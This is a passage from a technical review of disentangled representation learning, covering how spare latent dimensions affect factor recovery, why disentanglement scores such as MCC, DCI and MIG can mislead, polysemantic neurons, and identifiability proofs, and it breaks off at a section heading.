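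*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) varies the number of latent dimensions on data with eight factors. LeJEPA trains an encoder without a decoder. It pulls together the codes of two related views, such as neighbouring video frames, and pushes the distribution of all codes towards a standard Gaussian. With up to 16 latents, the surplus ones collapsed and linear recovery of the factors stayed near 0.99. With 32 or 64, some runs lost a factor.

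Their theory suggests why the surplus latents collapse. Eight factors can fill more than eight uncorrelated latents only through nonlinear functions, like the cosines that satisfy DIP-VAE-I. These functions are less correlated between the two views than linear ones are. If a factor has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a purely quadratic function of it has a correlation of 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Filling a spare latent therefore makes the two codes harder to match. But LeJEPA recovers the factors only up to a rotation, so each active latent may still mix all eight.

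Some methods have no good way to leave a latent empty. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) fitted six latents to data with three true components. The paper's method and β-TCVAE both recovered the three components well, and the paper's method filled the other three latents with dummies. Independent component analysis failed because it looks for six independent components and only three exist. The paper aligned the latents with the true components before measuring recovery, so good recovery does not mean that each component had its own latent.

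*ARD-VAE* (2025) estimates which latents are relevant. Starting from ten, it kept close to the true number of factors on both dSprites and Shapes3D. The paper gave the competing methods six latents from the start, an advantage it acknowledges most users would not have. *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) compared several sizes for a model of how materials look. The version with six latents appeared the most disentangled and left none unused. This is only mild evidence against spare latents, because it rests partly on visual judgement.

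In *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024), scores on pairs of dSprites images generally improved with the number of dimensions and levelled off above 512. The model represents the value of each factor with a whole vector instead of a single latent, then combines the vectors. More dimensions probably helped because long random vectors interfere little with one another. The cosine between two of them is typically around 1/√D for D dimensions, or 0.04 at 512. This explanation does not apply to codes in which each factor should have its own latent.

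*Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) varied the number of latents from 2 to 512 and also found gains up to a point. But it measured clustering and classification, and an entangled code can do well at both.

A sweep will also show gains if it starts with too few latents, and the number needed can exceed the number of factors. Kalinin calculates that a region of latent space where k continuous factors vary and c classes meet needs at least k + c − 1 latents to keep them all separate, because moving continuously between c classes takes c − 1 directions. dSprites has four roughly continuous factors and three shapes. If all three shapes meet somewhere in the code, the model needs six latents there, and probably a seventh to represent a full circle of rotation. Going from five latents to seven could therefore improve disentanglement on dSprites without giving the model more latents than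 it needs.

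## Can disentanglement scores be trusted when there are spare dimensions?

Disentanglement scores can't be trusted on their own when there are spare dimensions. Adding latents can raise or lower a score even when the code is just as entangled as before, and one score can rise while another falls on the same code. Comparing model sizes can therefore seem to show that spare dimensions help or hurt disentanglement when only the score has changed.

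*An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that high-dimensional models rarely disentangle fully unless training encourages it, especially when latents outnumber factors. It also found that the standard disentanglement scores are unreliable for such models. On dSprites, an untrained network with 1,000 latents scored 19.8 out of 100 on DCI disentanglement, one of the most popular scores, while a trained VAE with ten latents scored 12.3.

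### How the scores work

All the main scores need the true factor values for a sample of n images.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the usual choice in research on identifiability. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC and R². To compute MCC, researchers take the absolute correlation between every latent and every factor, then pair each factor with a different latent so that the average correlation over the pairs is as high as possible. That average is the score. Every latent is paired when m = d, but when there are spare dimensions, the unpaired latents don't count toward the score. MCC is therefore closest to the lenient reading of disentanglement, in which some subset of the latents recovers the factors.

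The same name is also used for other calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a small network to predict each factor from each latent, then picks the best latent for each factor, even if two factors share the same latent. With a flexible enough network, the packed code (6i + j, 0) would get a perfect score even though the first latent carries both factors.

R² is the share of each factor's variance that a linear readout of all the latents explains, averaged over the factors. It works for any m, but *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) notes that it can't detect linear mixing, whereas MCC can.

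Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a readout to predict the factors and record how much each latent contributes to each prediction. Let qᵢⱼ be the share of latent i's total importance that goes to factor j. The latent's score is

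Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ / log d

A latent's score is 1 if it matters to only one factor and 0 if it matters equally to all of them. DCI disentanglement is the average of these scores, weighted by each latent's total importance, so inactive latents get no weight. The measure therefore allows m to exceed d, but it assumes that a latent's importance to the readout reflects what the latent contains. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's spread over the latents, so it measures compactness.

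*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which is high only if one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does. Splitting a factor across latents or copying it into several therefore lowers the score. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that MIG doesn't measure modularity directly, because the latent with the most information about one factor may also carry information about another.

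### A code with a duplicated latent

Suppose the white square has a position p and a width s, each coded as 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The code (p, p, s) stores the position twice.

Each factor holds one bit of information. Both copies of the position carry the whole bit, so the gap for position is 1 − 1 = 0. Only one latent carries the width, so the gap for width is 1. MIG is the average of the two gaps, 0.5.

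For DCI, the readout can take the position from either copy or from both. Whichever it does, no latent matters to more than one factor, so the disentanglement score is 1. The same arithmetic works for other codes:

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (p, p, s) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (p, s, p + s) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (p + s, p − s) | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

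(The DCI column assumes a sparse readout, one that uses as few latents as it can.)

MIG gives the same score whether the third latent is a harmless copy or a mix of the factors. The other three scores are unaffected by the mixed latent because the first two latents are enough to recover all the factors.

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much more information the best latent carries about a factor than the second best, averaged over factors. If a code with 1,000 latents stores each of two factors 500 times, MIG is zero even though each latent encodes only one factor. Periodic factors cause a similar problem. The sine and cosine of a hue carry equal information about it, so a model that stores them in separate latents has a gap of zero for that factor. Three of the six factors in Shapes3D are hues, so a model that encodes all three this way can't score above 0.5.

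The faint traces that inactive latents keep in their means can also lower MIG, because mutual information doesn't depend on scale. Locatello and colleagues compute MIG from the means, whereas the original version used noisy samples.

### Codes built by hand

Joshi and colleagues calculated codes directly from the factors instead of training encoders, so they knew how entangled each code was, and any misleading result had to come from the score. In their main test of spare dimensions, they used five independent factors and 1,000 samples and increased the number of latents without changing the type of code.

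Rescaled copies of the factors did not distort MCC, DCI disentanglement or R², however many copies there were. But when every latent was a linear mix of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 at m/d = 1.5 to about 0.80 at m/d = 10.

The likely reason is that the readout has more latents to choose from. If each latent encodes a random direction in the space of five equally strong factors, the best latent for a given factor typically has a correlation of 0.74 with it when there are seven latents, and 0.90 when there are fifty. A sparse readout puts most of its weight on these best-matching latents. MCC selects the best matches directly, so it should rise for the same reason.

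The higher score is fair under the lenient reading, but most of the fifty latents mix factors as much as before, so the code as a whole is no more disentangled.

MCC had the opposite problem when a code split each factor across several latents. With two latents per factor (m/d = 2), Joshi and colleagues stored the factor's sine and cosine. For larger codes, they divided each factor's range into intervals and gave each interval its own latent, so that only one latent per factor was active at a time. MCC fell from about 0.85 at m/d = 2 to about 0.65 at m/d = 10, even though each factor's latents still determined it completely. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

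Joshi and colleagues call this a failure of MCC, which is fair if disentanglement means that every latent is clean. But their own definition of recovery requires some set of d latents to recover the d factors. The codes with many intervals don't do this, so the lower MCC would be correct under that definition.

R² failed in another case, where each factor had a clean but nonlinear latent and the spare latents were nonlinear mixtures of several factors. The score fell sharply as the number of latents grew. Extra latents can't make the best possible readout worse, so the readout was presumably overfitting its 800 training samples.

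### Scores for pure noise

Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for a code of random numbers when m was half the number of samples, and about 0.95 when m equalled the number of samples. Such a code should score close to zero.

These high scores come from chance correlations. If a latent and a factor are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n images is typically about 1/√n in size. MCC looks for the best of m latents for each factor, and the largest of m draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations from zero. Multiplying the two gives an approximate floor for the MCC of pure noise:

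√(2 log m / n)

The number of factors doesn't appear, because extra factors repeat the search without making any one search easier.

Joshi and colleagues measured 0.83 in a case where they list a floor of only 0.48, a value that matches ten latents and 20 samples. They attribute most of the difference to the behaviour of correlations in small samples, but that effect seems too small. Under the exact distribution for Gaussian data given in *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), the largest of ten chance correlations in 20 samples is typically about 0.42. The 0.83 is therefore hard to explain, although MCC clearly does give noise higher scores when samples are few.

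Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when m/n is above 0.1. But the floor depends on log m and n separately, so the ratio can mislead:

| Latents (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Approximate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Chance correlations are a minor problem in the usual tests, which have ten latents and thousands of labelled images. They matter more when a large network has only a few hundred labels. R² stays near zero for noise because researchers compute it on samples the readout has not seen. DCI disentanglement rises moderately when m is large relative to n.

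Estimates of mutual information also tend to be above zero when a latent and a factor are unrelated. Locatello and colleagues sort each latent's values into 20 bins over 10,000 images. For a factor with 32 possible values, chance alone then produces an estimate of up to about 0.03 nats. A latent that encodes the factor perfectly carries log 32, or 3.47 nats, so the error hardly affects MIG, which uses only two latents per factor.

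Estimation error could seriously affect a score that adds up information over all the latents. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* proposes such a score, MED, which uses DCI's formula but replaces the readout's importances with mutual information. On dSprites, all the VAEs in that study scored worse on MED as their number of latents rose from ten. If 990 of a model's 1,000 latents are inactive, the mutual information they appear to share with one factor by chance could add up to 29 nats, more than eight times what a perfect latent carries. Estimation error may therefore explain at least part of the fall. It may not explain all of it, because scores also fell on a version of MED that keeps only the two cleanest latents for each factor.

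### Separating size from ease of use

A larger code can also be easier to use without being any less entangled. Eastwood and colleagues extended DCI to measure these properties separately with DCI-ES, which adds measures of explicitness and size.

Explicitness is measured by training a series of increasingly powerful readouts and plotting each one's error against its capacity. If the simplest readout reaches the lowest error, explicitness is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from a baseline guess to the best possible value as capacity grows, explicitness is 0. In general, explicitness is 1 − A/B, where A is the area between the error curve and a horizontal line at its lowest error, and B is the same area for the straight-line case. Size is d/m.

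They tried this on autoencoders of different sizes, trained on photographs of a robot arm with seven factors:

| Latents | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size (d/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Going from 10 latents to 500 adds almost no information about the factors but makes that information much easier to extract, partly because a linear readout of 500 latents has fifty times as many weights to adjust. Someone who saw only how well a simple readout performed might conclude that the larger model had separated the factors better.

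Models with the same number of latents can also differ in disentanglement but have nearly the same explicitness. With ten latents each and a neural network as the readout, a β-VAE scored 0.46 for disentanglement and 0.74 for explicitness, while an ordinary VAE scored 0.15 and 0.71.

DCI-ES doesn't fix the problem with the DCI disentanglement score itself. When Eastwood and colleagues used raw pixels as the code and a random forest as the readout, the pixels scored 0.84 for disentanglement, more than twice the β-VAE's 0.39. With a neural network as the readout, the order reversed, with the pixels at 0.22 and the β-VAE at 0.46. The forest could probably find a few pixels, among thousands, that were each useful for only one factor.

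### Controls for a sound comparison

These problems can bias a test of spare dimensions in either direction. If MIG or MCC falls as m grows, the model may only be copying or splitting factors across latents that are all clean. If DCI disentanglement rises, the readout may only have more latents to choose from. A convincing comparison needs several controls:

- **Matched dimensions.** Eastwood and Williams gave every model ten latents so that the comparison would be fair. Even then, one model may use five of its latents and another all ten, so the number of active latents matters too. A study that varies m on purpose can score a clean code and a mixed code, both built by hand, at every size. This shows how far the score moves by itself.
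- **A random-code baseline.** Joshi and colleagues recommend computing every score on random numbers with the same m, n and d. An untrained network of the same size is a useful second baseline, because it shows how much of the score comes from the images and the architecture.
- **Several scores.** High DCI disentanglement with low completeness suggests copying or splitting, while high R² with low MCC suggests linear mixing. R² or informativeness is also needed to detect lost factors. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC stayed at 1 when a code kept only one of ten factors, and proved that DCI disentanglement can also approach 1 when factors are missing.
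- **The same readout and enough samples.** Eastwood and Williams scored the same VAE at 0.67 with a sparse linear readout and 0.86 with a random forest. That gap is larger than any difference between the VAE, the β-VAE and a third model, InfoGAN, under either readout. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, DCI disentanglement needed at least 500 samples to settle, even with only five factors.
- **Separate data for choosing latents.** If researchers use labels to pick the best d latents out of m, they should pick them on one set of images and score them on another. Otherwise, a larger m gives them more chances to find a latent that fits by luck.

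## Do networks trained for other tasks separate the factors?

Networks trained to classify, predict or generate images often learn representations from which a linear decoder can recover each factor. They much less reliably give each factor its own neuron, even when they have more neurons than factors. Linear recovery also tends to depend on training tasks that together involve every factor, so the tasks may be acting as a disentangling objective.

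These networks usually have no separate layer of latents, so researchers treat the neurons of a hidden layer as the latents. They also tend to speak of features, such as "contains a dog", rather than factors. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. For example, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

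### When are the neuron axes special?

A layer's axes are arbitrary if only linear operations write to it and read from it, as in a linear autoencoder. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that each neuron in such a layer can combine several features even when there are as many neurons as features.

The features may still have perfectly separate directions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, distinguish between features whose directions are merely rotated away from the neuron axes and features whose directions overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it makes overlap unavoidable. Both rotation and overlap make neurons polysemantic, but adding neurons can remove only the overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,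 therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than by what single neurons respond to.

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the code's orientation relative to the neuron axes can affect what the network computes. For example, a ReLU turns the two-neuron code (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the code clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later rotation can recover the 1. Training can therefore favour one orientation over another.

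However, the favoured axes need not be the factors. Suppose a network has to say whether the white square's position p plus its width s exceeds some value c. A single neuron can compute this as ReLU(p + s − c), which mixes the two factors. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, nonlinearities concentrate meaning in single neurons to a modest extent, but polysemantic neurons remain.

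The rest of the architecture may matter more than researchers used to think. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) revisited InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. After architectural changes of a kind now used to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with no change in the size of the model or its training data. However, an interpretable neuron doesn't have to represent a single factor. A neuron for "dog facing left" would be easy to interpret but would still mix the kind of animal with its direction.

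### Two features in one neuron, by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that unrelated features can end up in the same neuron even when a network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an informal write-up of the work, describes the simplest case, an autoencoder with d features and m ≥ d neurons. Each training example contains exactly one feature. Feature i has one weight per neuron, listed in Wᵢ, and the network uses the same weights to encode and decode. A ReLU on the output sets negative values to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the neurons' absolute activations.

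Reconstruction is perfect when every Wᵢ has length 1 and no two point in similar directions (Wᵢ · Wⱼ ≤ 0). Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions, but so does storing "dog" as +1 and "aeroplane" as −1 in the same neuron. When a dog appears, the aeroplane output is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero.

The penalty drives each feature towards a single neuron. If we ignore the other features for a moment, gradient descent changes the weight Wᵢₖ between feature i and neuron k at a rate proportional to

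(1 − |Wᵢ|²) Wᵢₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ)

The first term is larger for larger weights, whereas the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights of size above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.01 and |Wᵢ|² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks to zero. As the length of Wᵢ gets closer to 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until one neuron is left, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

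The expected number of shared neurons follows from counting pairs:

1. Every neuron is equally likely to start with a feature's largest weight, so two given features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m.
2. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, so we should expect d(d − 1)/2m collisions.
3. In half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign. The features then interfere with each other, and at least one of them loses that neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, as with the dog and the aeroplane, and nothing pushes the features apart.
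4. That leaves about d(d − 1)/4m polysemantic neurons, or roughly d²/4m.

The number of features is squared because each new feature can collide with every one already there. For 256 features the formula gives:

| Neurons (m) | Neurons per feature | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 |
| 512 | 2 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 |

*Incidental polysemanticity* reports experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the d²/m trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

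Spare neurons help in this model. With 4,096 neurons, only about eight of the 256 features share a neuron, so nearly all the features have a neuron to themselves. The code still almost always fails the strict standard that no neuron is shared. If collisions are roughly independent, the chance of meeting that standard is only about e⁻⁴, or 2%.

The model's penalty on activations also pushes each neuron to respond to a single feature. Without that penalty, rotating the code would not change the loss and every neuron would respond to every feature, as acknowledged in the write-up's comment thread. The model therefore doesn't show whether a network would separate features without such pressure. It does show that random starting weights can leave some features mixed even with a sparsity penalty and plenty of neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect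 as the penalty.

It is doubtful how far the result applies to the factors in this report. One commenter on the write-up predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features could appear together. If a neuron stores a dog as +1 and an aeroplane as −1, the two cancel when both are in the same picture, and the neuron registers neither. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, which is reasonable for dogs and aeroplanes. But every picture of the white square has both a position and a width, so storing them with opposite signs in one neuron would fail on nearly every picture.

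To separate two features that share a neuron, the write-up suggests copying the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and resuming training, in the hope that each copy will represent one feature. This changes the path of training but not the loss, which makes sense if the features were mixed because of the path training happened to take.

### The same picture drawn by two networks

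In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that networks trained by gradient descent towards a fixed objective tend to develop a "fractured entangled representation". (This is not the Kumar behind DIP-VAE.) Fractured means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled means that things which should vary separately affect one another. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation.

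The test uses small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole picture. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also gives a picture, which shows the neuron's response to every input.

The comparison had four steps.

1. Kumar and colleagues took three networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind the chosen pictures and gradually added neurons and connections. The three networks draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple.
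2. They rebuilt each one as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function.
3. They gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture at 256 by 256 pixels. The results looked identical to the originals.
4. They compared the activation maps of the two networks, then changed single weights and watched what happened to the picture.

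In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and 12 layers pass before symmetry appears at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network might widen the mouth or close one eye, and one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple. Similar changes in the trained copies usually break the symmetry or distort several parts at once.

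The trained network could contain the same clean features along rotated directions, which looking at individual neurons would miss. Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they plotted each layer's principal components instead of its neurons. The skull network looked only slightly more organised, though they acknowledge that principal components are only one of many possible sets of axes. Second, they changed weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network still produced sensible variations and the trained one still produced distortions. Networks that used only ReLUs gave similarly disorganised maps.

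This is striking, but it rests on comparing three pictures by eye, with no numerical score. It is also unclear whether mouth width counts as a factor here. The network is trained on one skull, and its training examples differ only in pixel location, which it receives as input. Nothing in the data shows that mouths can vary in width, so it is hard to count the lack of a weight that controls mouth width as a failure.

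The evolved network's ancestors drew other pictures, including symmetrical and face-like ones, and people chose which to keep. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) says that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes lead to variations that people find compelling. This amounts to selecting for something very close to disentanglement. The evolved networks therefore show that this architecture can produce disentangled codes, but those codes also arose under selection pressure.

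Gradient descent itself may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave an evolutionary algorithm the Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The algorithm found networks with considerably more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a single target matters more than the choice of optimiser. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training one network on many skulls would lead it to represent the two sides as one pattern.

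*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), one reply to the hypothesis, interprets it in terms of equivalent codes: two networks can give the same outputs for every input but respond differently when someone changes their internals. On that reading, the skulls are another example of the freedom that lets an autoencoder mix its latents without raising its loss. Another reply, a post on the Emerging Scholars blog (2025), questions whether evolution generally leads to factored codes, since many genes influence many human traits. That is a fair caution about the biological analogy, but it doesn't affect the comparison of pictures.

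In the most useful follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder alongside the original network to reconstruct its activations. Two of the team also worked on the original paper. The first network had to do its task while keeping its activations easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. On the butterfly, this gave nearly the same picture as ordinary training, but the neurons followed the butterfly's structure much better.

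They also measured how quickly a small transformer learned division modulo 97, a test that relies less on visual judgement. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. In one run with weight decay, the network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps and took about 79,000 to generalise. Adding the new penalty to weight decay cut the number of steps needed to generalise by a factor of about 12 at the median of eight runs. This doesn't measure disentanglement, but it is evidence that the regular patterns have a practical benefit. It also means that gradient descent can reach more regular codes when the loss rewards them, as the claim under examination would predict.

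### Many tasks at once

Results from neuroscience-inspired work look much more favourable. Johnston and Fusi (2023) reported that feedforward networks trained on several tasks develop "abstract" representations, in which each factor varies along its own straight line and the lines are roughly perpendicular. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) extended this result to networks that process a sequence of noisy observations, and proved conditions under which such representations must form.

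In their set-up, D factors take random values, and the network receives repeated noisy measurements of them, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. It must answer N yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary the factors lie on. The theorem requires that there are at least as many questions as factors, that the boundaries together cover every direction in factor space, and that the measurements are noisy. Under these conditions, a network that outputs the correct probability for every answer must contain the best available estimate of all D factors. With the usual sigmoid outputs, a linear rule can approximately read that estimate from the network's hidden state.

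In the white square example, suppose one question is whether p + s is positive and another is whether p − s is positive, with both factors centred on zero. After averaging its measurements, the network estimates that p = 0.1 and s = 0.05, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in every direction.

- The estimate lies 0.106 from the first boundary, or 1.06 standard deviations, so the correct answer is "yes, with probability 86%".
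- It lies 0.035 from the second boundary, or 0.35 standard deviations, so the correct answer is "yes, with probability 64%".

We can recover the two distances from 86% and 64%, and the distances give p + s = 0.15 and p − s = 0.05. Half the sum of these two values is the position, 0.10, and half their difference is the width, 0.05. The theorem needs noise because without it both answers would simply be yes, and we couldn't recover the distances.

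The experiments matched the theory. Recurrent networks could generalise to unseen combinations of factors once there were at least as many tasks as factors, and the factors' directions became perpendicular with more tasks. In GPT-2-style transformers, the directions were perpendicular as soon as there were as many tasks as factors. The theory also applies to imperfect networks. If their errors on different tasks are independent, the error in the recovered factors shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so using four times as many tasks about halves the error.

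But this result is about linear readout. A network with one neuron for p + s and another for p − s would answer both questions perfectly, but its code would be explicit without being modular, like the code made of the square's two edges. Vafidis and colleagues describe the neurons in their trained networks as mixed.

Perpendicular directions don't necessarily correspond to individual factors, because the sum and difference of two equally strong factors also have perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues can find the factors' directions because they know the factors' true values and can fit a readout to them.

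Much of the apparent conflict with the work on polysemantic neurons comes from this difference in what people measure. Lecomte and colleagues study what a single neuron responds to. A linear readout can combine any number of neurons, so it can succeed even on a layer in which every neuron is polysemantic.

The tasks also push the network to separate the factors. The loss has no disentangling term, but the labels carry a good deal of information about the factors. If the only task depended on p + s, nothing in training would push the network to retain p − s, and the theorem would not guarantee that it did. Even a hundred tasks would not guarantee that the network recovers the width if they all concerned position. The task boundaries are also straight in the true factors, which rules out codes that bend them.

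The result depends little on spare dimensions. The answers come from a linear readout of the hidden layer followed by a sigmoid, so the same algebra recovers the factors regardless of the layer's width, but it does not determine what the remaining dimensions contain.

### Ordinary classifiers

Most classifiers learn one set of labels rather than many separate tasks, but a similar argument applies to them. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that a classifier can recover the factors up to a linear map. Roeder and colleagues had related classifiers' codes only to one another, not to the process that generated the data.

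It assumes that the factors form a point z on a sphere, and that each class c has a centre vᶜ on the same sphere. Examples of a class cluster around its centre with a density proportional to exp(κ vᶜ · z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. It also assumes that the image determines z, that the centres are numerous and spread out, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

If the classes are equally common, the true probability of class c is proportional to exp(κ vᶜ · z). A standard classifier computes a probability proportional to exp(wᶜ · f(x)), where f(x) is the code and wᶜ is a list of weights for the class. At the lowest loss the two must agree, and comparing class c with a reference class 0 gives

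κ(vᶜ − v⁰) · z = (wᶜ − w⁰) · f(x)

Each class other than the reference supplies one such equation. Once the equations cover all d directions, we can solve for z as a linear function of f(x). This takes at least d + 1 classes, so five factors require at least six, and a two-class classifier has too few. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, well above that minimum.

Reizinger and colleagues first proved the result for a method that treats every training image as its own class, then extended it to ordinary labels. They also tested it outside the theory's assumptions. On a standard disentanglement benchmark, networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered the factors up to a linear map. A linear rule could also recover stand-ins for the factors from the codes of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

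The theorem assumes that the code has exactly as many dimensions as there are factors. With a wider code, the equations above still make z a linear function of f(x), but they don't constrain directions that the class weights don't use. The spare dimensions could then hold duplicates, mixtures or nothing without affecting any prediction. Even without spare dimensions, the linear map may mix the factors.

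The labels don't need to name the factors. Reizinger and colleagues stress that the classes need not even be meaningful, but telling them apart must require information about every direction in factor space. A classifier that only had to distinguish wide squares from narrow ones could discard position. Varied classes favour a space that contains all the factors, as varied questions do in the multi-task work, but neither favours aligning the axes of that space with the factors.

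### Next-token prediction with dimensions to spare

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is the work most directly relevant to spare dimensions. It trained transformers, without separate tasks or class labels, to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences generated by several hidden parts that vary independently. To predict well, a network has to track how likely each hidden state is.

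A network can store probabilities for the states of several parts in two ways. A joint code stores a probability for every combination of states, and a factored code stores the probabilities for each part separately. With five parts that have three states each, the joint code has 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, which must add up to one, so it needs 242 dimensions. The factored code needs two dimensions for each part, or ten in all. It loses no information when the parts are independent given what the network has seen.

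A narrow network might use the factored code only because the joint code doesn't fit. The experiment therefore included models with far more dimensions than the joint code requires, and they still learned the factored code. Neither a lack of dimensions nor a disentangling penalty can explain this result, so it is the best evidence here against the idea that models with extra dimensions mix the factors by default.

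However, the network represents each part in its own group of dimensions. A part with three states needs two numbers to describe its probabilities, so a single neuron can't represent it, and a rotation within the pair would keep the parts just as separate. The training data are also unusually helpful, because each new symbol gives the network another prediction to get right and the sequences come from independent parts, which real text might not.

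## Under what assumptions can the factors be recovered, and must their number be known?

A model can provably recover the factors if we assume something more than their independence. Depending on the theorem, the added assumption is labels attached to the pictures, clusters in the factors' distribution, or limits on how the factors change a picture. Most of the proofs require exactly as many latents as factors. The few others rely on some feature of the data that separates factors from noise.

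### Why spare dimensions break the usual proof

Most recovery proofs compare two ways of generating the same pictures. The true process g turns the factors z into pictures, and a trained decoder r turns latents into the same pictures with the same frequencies. If r is one-to-one, the picture generated from z has exactly one latent vector, h(z) = r⁻¹(g(z)). The proof then uses an additional assumption to show that h can only reorder the factors and stretch or bend each one separately.

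With spare latent dimensions, the step that inverts the decoder r fails. If the latents vary freely in m dimensions but the pictures form a d-dimensional surface, with d < m, a continuous decoder must map many codes to the same picture. This follows from Brouwer's 1911 result that no continuous one-to-one map takes a region onto one of lower dimension. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, give the simplest case, a decoder r(a, b) = a that ignores its second input. We can apply any function to b without changing the pictures, so the data can't determine b.

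An ignored latent does no harm by itself. But when one picture can have several codes, the decoder can also move a factor from one latent to another depending on the value of a third, as in Lopez and colleagues' counterexample with a switch.

An ordinary autoencoder can avoid the problem because its codes fill only a d-dimensional surface in the latent space, and the decoder may be one-to-one on that surface. But h then has d inputs and m outputs, so proofs that use determinants or inverse matrices no longer apply. For example, the code (p, p², s) is different for every picture but still has a redundant latent.

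Having more pixels than factors causes no such trouble. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, proved that independent factors can be recovered in that setting, under a condition on which factors influence which pixels. For every factor, there must be a group of pixels that have only that factor in common. For example, a pixel that depends on position and width and another that depends on position and colour have only position in common. The learned decoder must also have no more connections from latents to pixels than the true process has from factors to pixels. More pixels make it easier to find such groups, but the theorem doesn't cover spare latents because it still requires the decoder to be one-to-one.

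### Labels and time

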